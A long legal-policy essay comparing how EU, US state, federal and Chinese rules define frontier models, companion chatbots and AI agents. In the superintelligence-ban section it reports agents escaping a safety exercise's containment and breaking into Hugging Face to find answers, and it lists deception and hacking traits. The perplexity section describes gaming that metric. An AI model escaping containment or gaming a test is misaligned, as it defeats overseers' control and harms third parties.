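A developer can estimate training compute from two published figures. Training runs text through the model in pieces called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. For every token, the computer first runs the model forwards to predict what comes next, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives:

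training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta reported for the largest of its first Llama 3 models in 2024, comes to 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens comes to 1.8 × 10^22, or 1/350 as many.

The formula covers one complete training run. It leaves out later training, and it overstates the compute for models that use only some of their parameters on each token.

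### The Commission's guidelines of July 2025

The European Commission published guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began. Its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) says the guidelines are meant to give companies legal certainty about when and how they must comply. *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), from SCL, a society of technology lawyers, reports that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

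The Commission's consultation draft that April used 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick. The small model's 1.8 × 10^22 operations lie between the two figures, so it would have been a general-purpose model under the draft but presumptively is not under the final guidelines, although it has three times the parameters that recital 98 mentions. Training it on 5.6 trillion tokens would bring it up to the final threshold, and some small models do get that much text or more. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission gave eight examples with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Their training took from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations, so at least one of them falls short of the threshold.

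The output condition excludes models that are large but narrow. The news site PYMNTS notes that a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if its training took 10^24 operations. The Commission's reasoning is strongest for language models, because so much work consists of reading and writing. It is weaker for text-to-image models, which can draw anything but do little else. Both conditions are indicative, so a provider can argue that a model above the threshold is too narrow, and the Commission can treat an unusually versatile model below it as general-purpose.

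Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes this when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 operations. A bank that trains it further on a billion tokens of its own documents uses 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations, one five-thousandth of that. The bank would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

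A modifier often cannot know how much compute went into training the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the fallback thresholds for this case, which are a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models. The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a modifier who does not know the training compute would cross the threshold at 3.3 × 10^22, about 1/63 of the threshold for one who does.

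The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Most businesses that adapt models would therefore not become model providers, though they may still be providers of an AI system.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, starts from the European Parliament's abandoned idea of a "foundation model", which it defines as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". According to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack, a "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes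 a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model.

The act then separates companies by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the framework must also cover internal use of their models. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing a short report with each new model and reporting critical incidents.

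A company can meet one condition without meeting the other. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it is not required to have a framework. A company with $100 billion in revenue has no obligations for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable the model is.

New York's RAISE Act originally used a financial test based on compute costs. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, and developers that had spent over $100 million in total on such training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, places its main duties on large developers, identified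 by revenue above $500 million.

Measuring what a company earns instead of what it spends favours laboratories that have raised billions from investors but sell almost nothing. Such a laboratory could spend $300 million on one training run. The legislature's version would have counted it as a large developer, but the amended act would not until it earned enough revenue. Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford the paperwork but a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

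The two states' laws still impose some different duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that RAISE requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California's deadlines vary with the incident's severity. Both laws apply only to developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power.

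### Two models under each law

The table places the two example models, assuming that both are general language models and that their developers train them no further.

| Rule | Size line | 70 billion parameters (6.3 × 10^24) | 3 billion parameters (1.8 × 10^22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model | 10^23, indicative | Inside | Outside, unless unusually general |
| EU systemic risk | 10^25, presumption | Outside, unless the Commission designates it | Outside, unless the Commission designates it |
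| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Outside | Outside |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Outside | Outside |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 | Outside | Outside |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None | Depends on what it can do | Depends on what it can do |
| China's generative AI measures | None | Inside if offered to the public | Inside if offered to the public |

The larger model took about a sixteenth of the training compute needed to meet California's threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach that threshold, a developer would need to train a model with about 500 billion parameters, all used on every token, on 33 trillion tokens. The EU duties on ordinary general-purpose models mostly require documentation for other firms' benefit, so it makes sense to apply them widely. The American laws address catastrophes, and their drafters wanted to reach only a handful of companies.

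### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, follows California's law closely. The July 2026 text from her office, *The FRONTIER Act*, gives a foundation model the same three features and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the count includes "any subsequent substantial modification". Trahan has since revised the bill.

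Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, put a revenue threshold into the definition of "frontier developer" itself, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A low-revenue developer of a huge model, which still has some duties in California, would have had none as a frontier developer under the draft. The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years.

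Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, both appeared around the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Trahan's revised bill. MONITOR would require a licence for advanced models and approval before their release. SAFE would have government evaluators test models before internal or external deployment. A developer that kept a model in-house could therefore postpone MONITOR approval but not avoid SAFE testing.

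The SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to keep within limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier development. California uses training compute to determine which companies have duties, whereas SAFE could make a limit on compute one of the duties. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would amount to a way of banning fully automated AI research.

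In their view, MONITOR would write the Trump administration's existing practice into law. As of October, that practice had no public definition. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not released its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

### Banning by capability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has no compute threshold. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, define artificial superintelligence in two ways, and a system needs to meet only one:

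- its mental abilities "match or exceed" those of people in many different fields or tasks, or someone could easily alter it so that they did;
- it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government.

Press reports made the first definition sound narrower. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". The words "match or" in the definition make it considerably broader, because researchers usually call a system that matches people artificial general intelligence (AGI) and use "superintelligence" for the stage beyond it. The summary does not specify whether a system has to match an average person or an expert, which could decide whether the ban covers today's best models.

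The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of its "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more of the traits. The table lists five, each with the argument that current systems have it and a narrower reading that might exclude those systems.

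| Trait | Why today's AI may have it | Narrower reading |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development | Developers already use AI for much of this work | Only a system that can run the whole process |
| Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers | Agents have done it | Hard to find one |
| "Uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A good chemistry tutor helps almost anyone | Only help that goes well beyond published sources |
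| Deceiving humans | A poker program bluffs | Only deception that no person asked for |
| Modifying its own functions | An agent can rewrite its own instruction file | Only changes to the trained parameters |

Reason's case rests largely on the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. Reason accepts that people could argue about "greatly accelerate", but "automate" has no qualifier like "greatly". On acceleration, it cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research.

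Judging by the bill's text, Reason's charge looks correct for the most capable models. A defender of the bill could reply that automating "the process" of AI research means doing all of it, and that people still direct the work at the leading laboratories, but that reply does not address hacking. Sanders's announcement cited a safety exercise in which, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment.

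When the bill came out, Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and spoke of possible medical breakthroughs. That fairly describes the pause, which is temporary and concerns advanced development, but the precursor ban is a separate provision with no size limit. The sponsors' summary does suggest a gentler approach, in which the new federal department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities" and would supervise destruction only for superintelligence itself. A company might then keep a model after removing the banned trait, though removing a trait as ordinary as deception would be a large undertaking.

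Whether the precursor ban is over-inclusive depends on what the sponsors want. They cited the abilities of existing models as the reason for the bill, so they meant it to reach the leading laboratories' current systems, and critics who object to that disagree with the policy more than with the drafting. The drafting does fail for small models. The 3-billion-parameter model could bluff at cards, so its owner would possess a system that deceives humans, which is one of the listed traits. A court could avoid this result by counting a listed trait only if it "could lead to" superintelligence in the system at hand, but prosecutors and companies would have to guess whether a court would read the ban that way.

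Having to guess what the law covers is serious because the penalties run to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The requirement that people of ordinary intelligence be able to understand a law is strictest for criminal statutes. Casar has since said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, should be a priority in the new Congress. That bill would need to define the term, which the current bill uses once without defining.

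### What training compute misses

Compute thresholds avoid these arguments. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure against the number of chips and the time they ran. Capability tests are possible only once a model exists, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. But a compute threshold is useful in law only while compute tracks what models can do, and the two can diverge in several ways.

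DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported that the final training run had cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The training compute was therefore about 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Using all the parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model over the EU's systemic-risk threshold. V3 competed with leading American models of the time, but its training compute was only a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

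A fixed compute threshold becomes less protective as training methods improve. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of performance, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations can match one that previously needed 10^26, but it falls outside California's definition.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's skill. Suppose the 3-billion-parameter model learned from a trillion tokens generated by a 500-billion-parameter model. Training the small model still took 1.8 × 10^22 operations. Generating the text took about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24, more than fifty times as much.

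The laws may differ on whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts. Recital 111 of the EU Act includes it in the compute for the systemic-risk threshold. If the Commission also includes it for the 10^23 threshold, the small model is a general-purpose model after all. California's law lists the training run and later modifications but does not mention data generation. Neither law counts the operations used to train the large model. The New York bill of June 2025 also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, but the small model would have fallen below that threshold.

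In reinforcement learning, which follows the main training, developers have a model attempt many problems and adjust its parameters to reward success. California and the EU both count this compute, so their definitions still work, although the simple formula no longer gives the total. The EU's one-third rule works less well. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from V3 mainly by reinforcement learning and later put the cost of that stage at about $294,000, roughly a twentieth of V3's. R1 was much better than V3 at mathematics and programming. If an outside company had done the same with V3's published parameters, it would have used far less than a third of the original compute, so the rule would not have presumed a significant change. The Commission could still find one, but it would have to make the case itself.

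**Computation at the time of use.** A model often gives better answers if it works through a problem at length or makes many attempts and keeps the best. None of this computation counts toward the training total. The Hugging Face break-in involved more than a thousand agents at once, but in California, New York and the EU, a model's legal status is the same whether one copy is running or a thousand.

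The thresholds are best defended as an easy first filter, followed by a closer look at the models that exceed them. The EU partly works this way, because the Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25. California's definition has no equivalent way to include a small but capable model, so such a model stays outside it until the threshold is changed.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

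On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise those limits only with proof of adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

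Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually came next, the product of those probabilities is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as a test for which models a law covers, because it measures the result of training rather than the resources used. If a developer found a training method ten times as efficient, its model would stay under a compute threshold, but the improvement would show in the model's perplexity. The proposal is for companies to agree on limits among themselves, though a legislature could write the same number into a definition.

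The measure would still miss some progress from reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems rather than predict ordinary text. A company at its perplexity limit could keep making its model more capable without its perplexity improving.

Companies could also game the measure by submitting a version of the model that spreads a little probability over unlikely tokens, which raises the perplexity while barely changing the answers users see. A law would at least have to specify which version to test and what text to use, and keep that text out of the training data. It would also need a common unit, because companies divide text into tokens differently and their per-token figures are not comparable. Even then, perplexity would not reflect the extra computation that users spend on each answer. A perplexity threshold would probably work better alongside a compute threshold than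 in place of one, since it could cover a model trained too efficiently to reach the compute threshold, while doctoring a perplexity score would not change the number of operations.

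## "Companion" services: defining by relationship

Laws on companion chatbots define a service by how it relates to its users, rather than by measures such as compute and perplexity, which describe a model before anyone uses it. New York, California and China have adopted such definitions since 2025. The definitions differ on whether coverage depends on the provider's intent, the software's capabilities or how people use it.

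Reported deaths and lawsuits prompted the American laws. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after long conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service where users create chatbots with personalities. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, explains that in the resulting lawsuit a federal court declined at an early stage to accept that free-speech law automatically protects a chatbot's output, and treated the app's design as a possible product defect. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who also died by suicide, sued OpenAI. *Companion chatbots* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a later bill, summarises their account that ChatGPT began by helping him with homework and became a substitute for human company.

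Chinese officials cited the Character.AI lawsuits too, along with an Italian penalty on the companion app Replika, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* They worried that users of any age might become emotionally dependent and withdraw from other people. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, writes in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that some chatbots make users feel guilty for trying to end a conversation.

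### China: the word "ongoing"

On 27 December 2025, the CAC published draft rules for products and services that offer the public emotional interaction by simulating "human personality traits, patterns of thinking, and communication styles". The draft did not define emotional interaction. Geopolitechs thought it was unclear whether an ordinary text chatbot would qualify, and Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) took the draft to cover personalised virtual assistants as well as companions.

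The CAC and four other agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction covered | Emotional | Ongoing and emotional |
| Exclusions | None | Customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education and research, where they involve no ongoing emotional interaction |
| Minors | Guardian must consent to companionship services | No virtual relatives or partners; guardian must consent to other covered services for under-14s |
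| Older users | No simulating their relatives | Safety guidance and warnings |
| Users who say they will harm themselves | A human operator takes over the conversation | Provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training models on users' chats | Separate consent for any chat data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |

A Japanese translation of the Cyberspace Administration of China's text, by the law firm City-Yuwa, exempts services such as work assistants only if they do not involve ongoing emotional interaction. A work assistant without such interaction already falls outside the basic definition, and one with it remains covered. On this reading, the exclusions reassure companies but do not exempt any service that the definition would otherwise cover.

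Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents the listed services as examples of tools that lack ongoing emotional interaction. The exclusion is better read as covering a work assistant only if it lacks such interaction, although a provider could take the examples to mean that every work assistant is exempt. If the drafters had wanted to exempt whole types of product, they would not have needed to mention emotional interaction in the exclusion.

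The measures do not say how long or how often people must talk to a service before the interaction is "ongoing". 段 and colleagues call the word the key to the definition. They place a single conversation with a customer-service bot outside the definition and long-term companionship inside it, which leaves many cases between the two unsettled. Even after the measures took effect, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Economic Information Daily, listed customer service among the areas that such services cover.

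A covered provider must assess the safety of its service and send a report to the provincial internet office when it launches the service or adds companion features to an existing one. It must do so again when new technology changes the service significantly, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Coverage does not depend on these thresholds, so a companion app with 300 users still needs a launch assessment. The thresholds let regulators review a service again once it is popular.

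The measures do not specify how to count users of a mixed product. Suppose an assistant has 5 million monthly users and 1 per cent of them treat it as a companion. The service is at half the threshold if only those 50,000 people count, and at fifty times the threshold if everyone does.

The generative AI measures still apply alongside the companion measures. The companion measures, unlike the generative AI ones, do not mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins thinks they probably do not apply to companies abroad.

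### California and New York

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot mainly by what it can do. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), it is an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The act gives two ways of meeting those needs, which are showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes three kinds of product:

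- a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- a video-game character that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex;
- a stand-alone voice assistant, such as a smart speaker, that does not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses.

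Operators must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person would be misled. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines AI companions by their design. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) describes an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". The system must do all three of the following: remember earlier conversations and preferences, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes customer-service systems, companies' internal tools, and any system "primarily designed and marketed"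 for efficiency, research or technical help. Mitrani, in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, reports that the duties on disclosure and suicidal users resemble California's, and that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls California's definition "slightly broader" than New York's because it does not require memory or uninvited questions. The difference is larger than that, because New York's definition also requires a system to ask uninvited how someone is feeling. Few general assistants do this, though many now remember their users and can hold a sympathetic conversation.

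The EU has no separate category for companions. The AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with a machine, whether it is a companion or an office tool. Its bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities also apply whatever the product is called. In April 2026, 段 and colleagues reported that some members of the European Parliament wanted to add AI companions to the high-risk category.

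### An office assistant that people confide in

Suppose a company sells an assistant for drafting reports and sorting email. It remembers earlier conversations and replies warmly, but it never brings up a user's feelings unless the user does first. Most customers use it only for work, but some also talk to it every evening about their loneliness or a failing marriage.

**California.** The assistant can meet a user's social needs, because it already does so for some users. The provider's best defence is the exemption for bots "used only for" productivity and similar purposes. The act does not specify whether this depends on customers' conduct, in which case the evening conversations end the exemption, or on the provider's purpose, in which case the product description might preserve it. The word "only" favours wider coverage, since a bot that people use for both work and comfort is not used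 only for work. Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm, notes that a chatbot's purpose is not decisive once the chatbot falls outside the exemptions. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warns that the definition could reach virtual assistants and chatbots on company websites.

New York's law almost certainly does not cover the assistant, which lacks one of the three features because it asks no uninvited emotional questions. Even if the provider added a daily "How are you feeling?", it could argue that it had designed and marketed the product primarily for efficiency. How customers use the assistant in the evening does not affect either point.

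In China, whether the rules cover a work assistant that some users confide in depends on what the company is providing to those users. Their conversations are emotional and continue for weeks, and the label "work assistant" does not help the company if the exclusion for such products is conditional. The company can reply that it offers a writing tool and that the users themselves make the interaction emotional. 段 and colleagues advise companies to judge a product by how it functions, but this helps less when the same product functions differently for different people.

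In *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement*, Dong and Wang (2026), law scholars at Xiamen University, call "emotional interaction" highly abstract. They propose amending the measures to apply only if building or maintaining an ongoing emotional relationship is a main function or feature of the service. That would probably exclude the office assistant, though the words "or feature" leave room for argument if the company advertises the assistant's warmth.

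| Law | What mainly decides | The office assistant | What could take the provider outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures | How the service functions | Arguable | Making it steer personal talk back to work |
| California SB 243 | What the system can do, then how it is used | Probably inside | Limiting what it can discuss; a new description helps only if the provider's purpose counts |
| New York's 2025 law | Design and marketing | Outside | Already outside |

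How a company describes its product matters most in New York, but a description alone does not secure the exemption there. A company that renamed its romantic companion app a "productivity coach" would meet the "marketed" half of the exemption but fail the "designed" half. The attorney general could prove this from the app's behaviour, such as the questions it asks, and perhaps from the company's internal documents. The state would have a harder case against a product built for work that its makers know many people now use for companionship. Because the exemption depends on primary design and marketing, such a product can stay exempt however common the other use becomes.

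### Narrow or broad

Narrow definitions exempt ordinary tools from duties that make little sense for them. China's measures require providers to ask for users' ages and emergency contacts, watch for extreme emotions and remind people of the time every two hours. Someone working on a budget all afternoon does not need these reminders, and an employer may not want its software supplier looking for signs of distress in employees' messages. Dong and Wang add that covering low-risk tools would spread regulators' attention too thinly.

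Chatbot companies also had a commercial reason to want the draft narrowed. Most consumer AI products in China train on users' conversations unless the user opts out. Geopolitechs predicted that the draft's requirement for separate consent would make such data almost impossible to obtain. If the draft's definition had covered general chatbots, the whole industry would have lost much of a valuable source of training data. The final text addressed this by narrowing both the definition and the consent rule.

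The argument for a narrow definition is stronger when a law's consequences are heavier. A 2025 California bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the bots were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it, saying that it might unintentionally amount to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, because few developers could promise that a general language model will never produce a given kind of answer. The same capability wording causes far fewer problems in SB 243, which mostly requires notices and a safety protocol.

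The argument against a narrower definition is that people also confide in products that aren't sold as companions. The Raine family's lawsuit concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, some testers used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together," according to a company report quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A law that covers only products designed as companions could miss the service that a lonely person already uses at school or work. It would also give a company a reason not to find out how many such users it has.

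California has moved further towards covering general assistants. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits minors' time with chatbots, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lecher names OpenAI, which supported the law, among the companies that could be liable for failing to act.

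The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) would go further still. The bill keeps the existing definition of an AI companion but places it inside a larger category, the "covered AI companion". This is any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which describes nearly every modern chatbot. The bill had reached third reading in the Senate when its sponsors last amended it, and it would take effect in January 2027.

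The bill then lists features that operators may not offer to minors, including claiming to be human, implying a personal relationship with the user, flattery, and using personal information that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier. The bill thus restricts the relationship and no longer uses it to decide whether a product is covered. Customer-service bots and tools for efficiency, research or technical help are exempt only if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Systems that a business uses internally or for its employees' productivity are exempt without that condition.

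The office assistant would probably be exempt where an employer provides it to staff for their work. It would not be exempt if its provider sold it directly to individuals, because it can discuss personal matters such as a marriage. The provider could restrict it to work topics, though it is difficult to make a general language model "unable" to discuss anything else. Otherwise the provider would have to remove the listed features or check that each person who gets them is an adult.

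This approach suits the hard case better than New York's current law because the duties depend on the features that cause concern rather than on marketing. The list needs work, though, because "flattery" is vague and a tutoring program that remembered a student's exam nerves from last week would break the twelve-hour rule. A simpler division would require every open-ended chatbot to respond properly to a suicidal user, and apply the bans on virtual partners and the reminders about time only to services that offer a relationship. Services need to know a user's age to enforce the bans but not to respond to a crisis, so most adults could use an office assistant without proving their age.

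## "Agent": a term most binding law lacks

If the company behind the office assistant lets it send the emails it drafts and pay the invoices it sorts, the assistant becomes an AI agent, and its mistakes can cost customers money. Few legislatures have given such programs a legal name. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveyed eleven official and industry descriptions of agentic AI and concluded that no widely adopted, binding definition exists. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, neither the AI Act nor the draft technical standards that support it use "agent" as a category.

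The European Commission sees no need for a legal definition of "agent". China's regulators published a definition in May 2026, but in a policy document rather than binding law. The United States has had a binding definition of an "electronic agent" since 2000, in a statute on electronic contracts.

### What makes a program an agent

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer surrounds it with ordinary code that runs in a loop. The code sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as an email account or a payment service, and the model produces text specifying which tool to use and how. The code carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. The loop repeats until the model's output indicates that it has finished.

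Osmond and Jego argue that the loop and the permissions behind it determine how much harm a system can do. They attribute no agency to a huge model that only answers questions, but a great deal to a small, old model that can write to a live database.

Existing definitions often pick out other features. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which Yang Qiongqian quotes in a slide presentation on agent security, defines an AI agent as anything automated that reacts to its surroundings and "takes actions to achieve its goals", which arguably includes a thermostat. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses the term "agentic AI" much more narrowly, only for a program that coordinates several other agents. A single model with access to a bank account would not qualify. Osmond and Jego rightly object that the number of models has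 little to do with the danger.

Their own proposal has a different flaw. They based it on the documentation of six companies that make agents, and it describes a system that adapts to human feedback and operates "within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read literally, it excludes the agents a regulator would most want to reach, those that ignore their instructions or were built without guardrails.

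### The Commission's argument

The Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of its AI Act help desk, that the Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", so agents need no category of their own. It reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface, that a model with an interface is an AI system, and that the Act's rules apply to every AI system and every general-purpose model.

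*AI Agents Under EU Law* calls the AI Act's omission of "agent" deliberate. Legislators defined AI systems by what the systems do so that new ways of building them would not require amending the Act.

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, agree that agents are AI systems. They point out that Article 3(1) introduces its list of outputs with "such as", so an action can be an output even though it is not listed. They also refine the Commission's account by noting that the agent is a system and only the component inside it can be a general-purpose model. If an agent can serve many purposes, it is also a "general-purpose AI system", a term the Act defines but attaches almost no extra duties to.

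The Commission qualifies its claim with "typically" because people use "agent" for different kinds of software, and it calls its thinking on the subject "preliminary".

The argument shows that the Act applies to agents, but the Commission can conclude that no new category is needed only if it also assumes that the Act's duties suit agents. China's deep synthesis provisions covered ChatGPT, but the duties they imposed suited it so badly that the CAC soon wrote a new rule.

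### The critics' argument

Osmond and Jego argue that the AI Act attaches duties to the wrong features and sometimes to the wrong people. In their view, an agent's risks come from its tools, permissions and loop. The Act instead assigns duties according to the purpose the provider declared in advance, and it divides responsibility between a provider who develops the system and a deployer who uses it. An agent works out its own steps, so its developer cannot foresee them. A customer who connects somebody else's model to a live database has changed what the system can do, but may not think of itself as a developer.

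The point about purpose is weaker than it looks, because "intended purpose" refers to what people use a system for, not to each step it takes. An agent for ranking job applicants is high-risk however it ranks them. Osmond and Jego also say, when criticising the UK's data protection regulator, that an agent's instructions and tools strictly limit what it can do. If so, its developer can foresee much of what it might do, for example that an agent with a payment tool may pay the wrong person.

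They also overstate the confusion about roles. Hacker and Holweg explain that a firm that builds an agent around another company's model is generally the provider of the resulting system. Under Article 25, a customer who turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use also becomes its provider. But the new provider has to show, for example, that the training data were suitable, and only the model's developer knows what those data were. Negotiators removed model developers from the duty to cooperate in Article 25(2), so a company can be clearly responsible under the Act and almost unable to comply. Hacker and Holweg propose restoring the duty.

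Their own case for a new category relies on a hypothetical agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops and tablets around the world. A fault could disable a great many machines. The code around the model creates risks that the rules on models do not address, and the model may be too small for those rules to apply. Installing updates on personal computers is also not on any of the Act's high-risk lists.

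Even so, Hacker and Holweg see "no major urgency" for reform. They think most of the risk originates in the model, and developers of the most capable models already have to manage it. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, will impose its main duties from December 2027, and people who suffer losses can sue. These arguments are reasonable for an agent built on one of the largest models, but weaker for one built on a small model, because the rules on systemic risk do not apply and a lawsuit comes only after the harm.

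### Whether coverage brings duties

The table shows how the Act applies to four kinds of agent that Hacker and Holweg discuss. The Act's bans, such as the one on harmful manipulation, and its softened duty on staff AI literacy apply to all four.

| Agent | High-risk? | Main further duties on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | From December 2027: logs, human oversight, data quality, robustness |
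| Books flights and restaurant tables | No | Telling people they are dealing with AI if it talks to them directly; marking text it generates |
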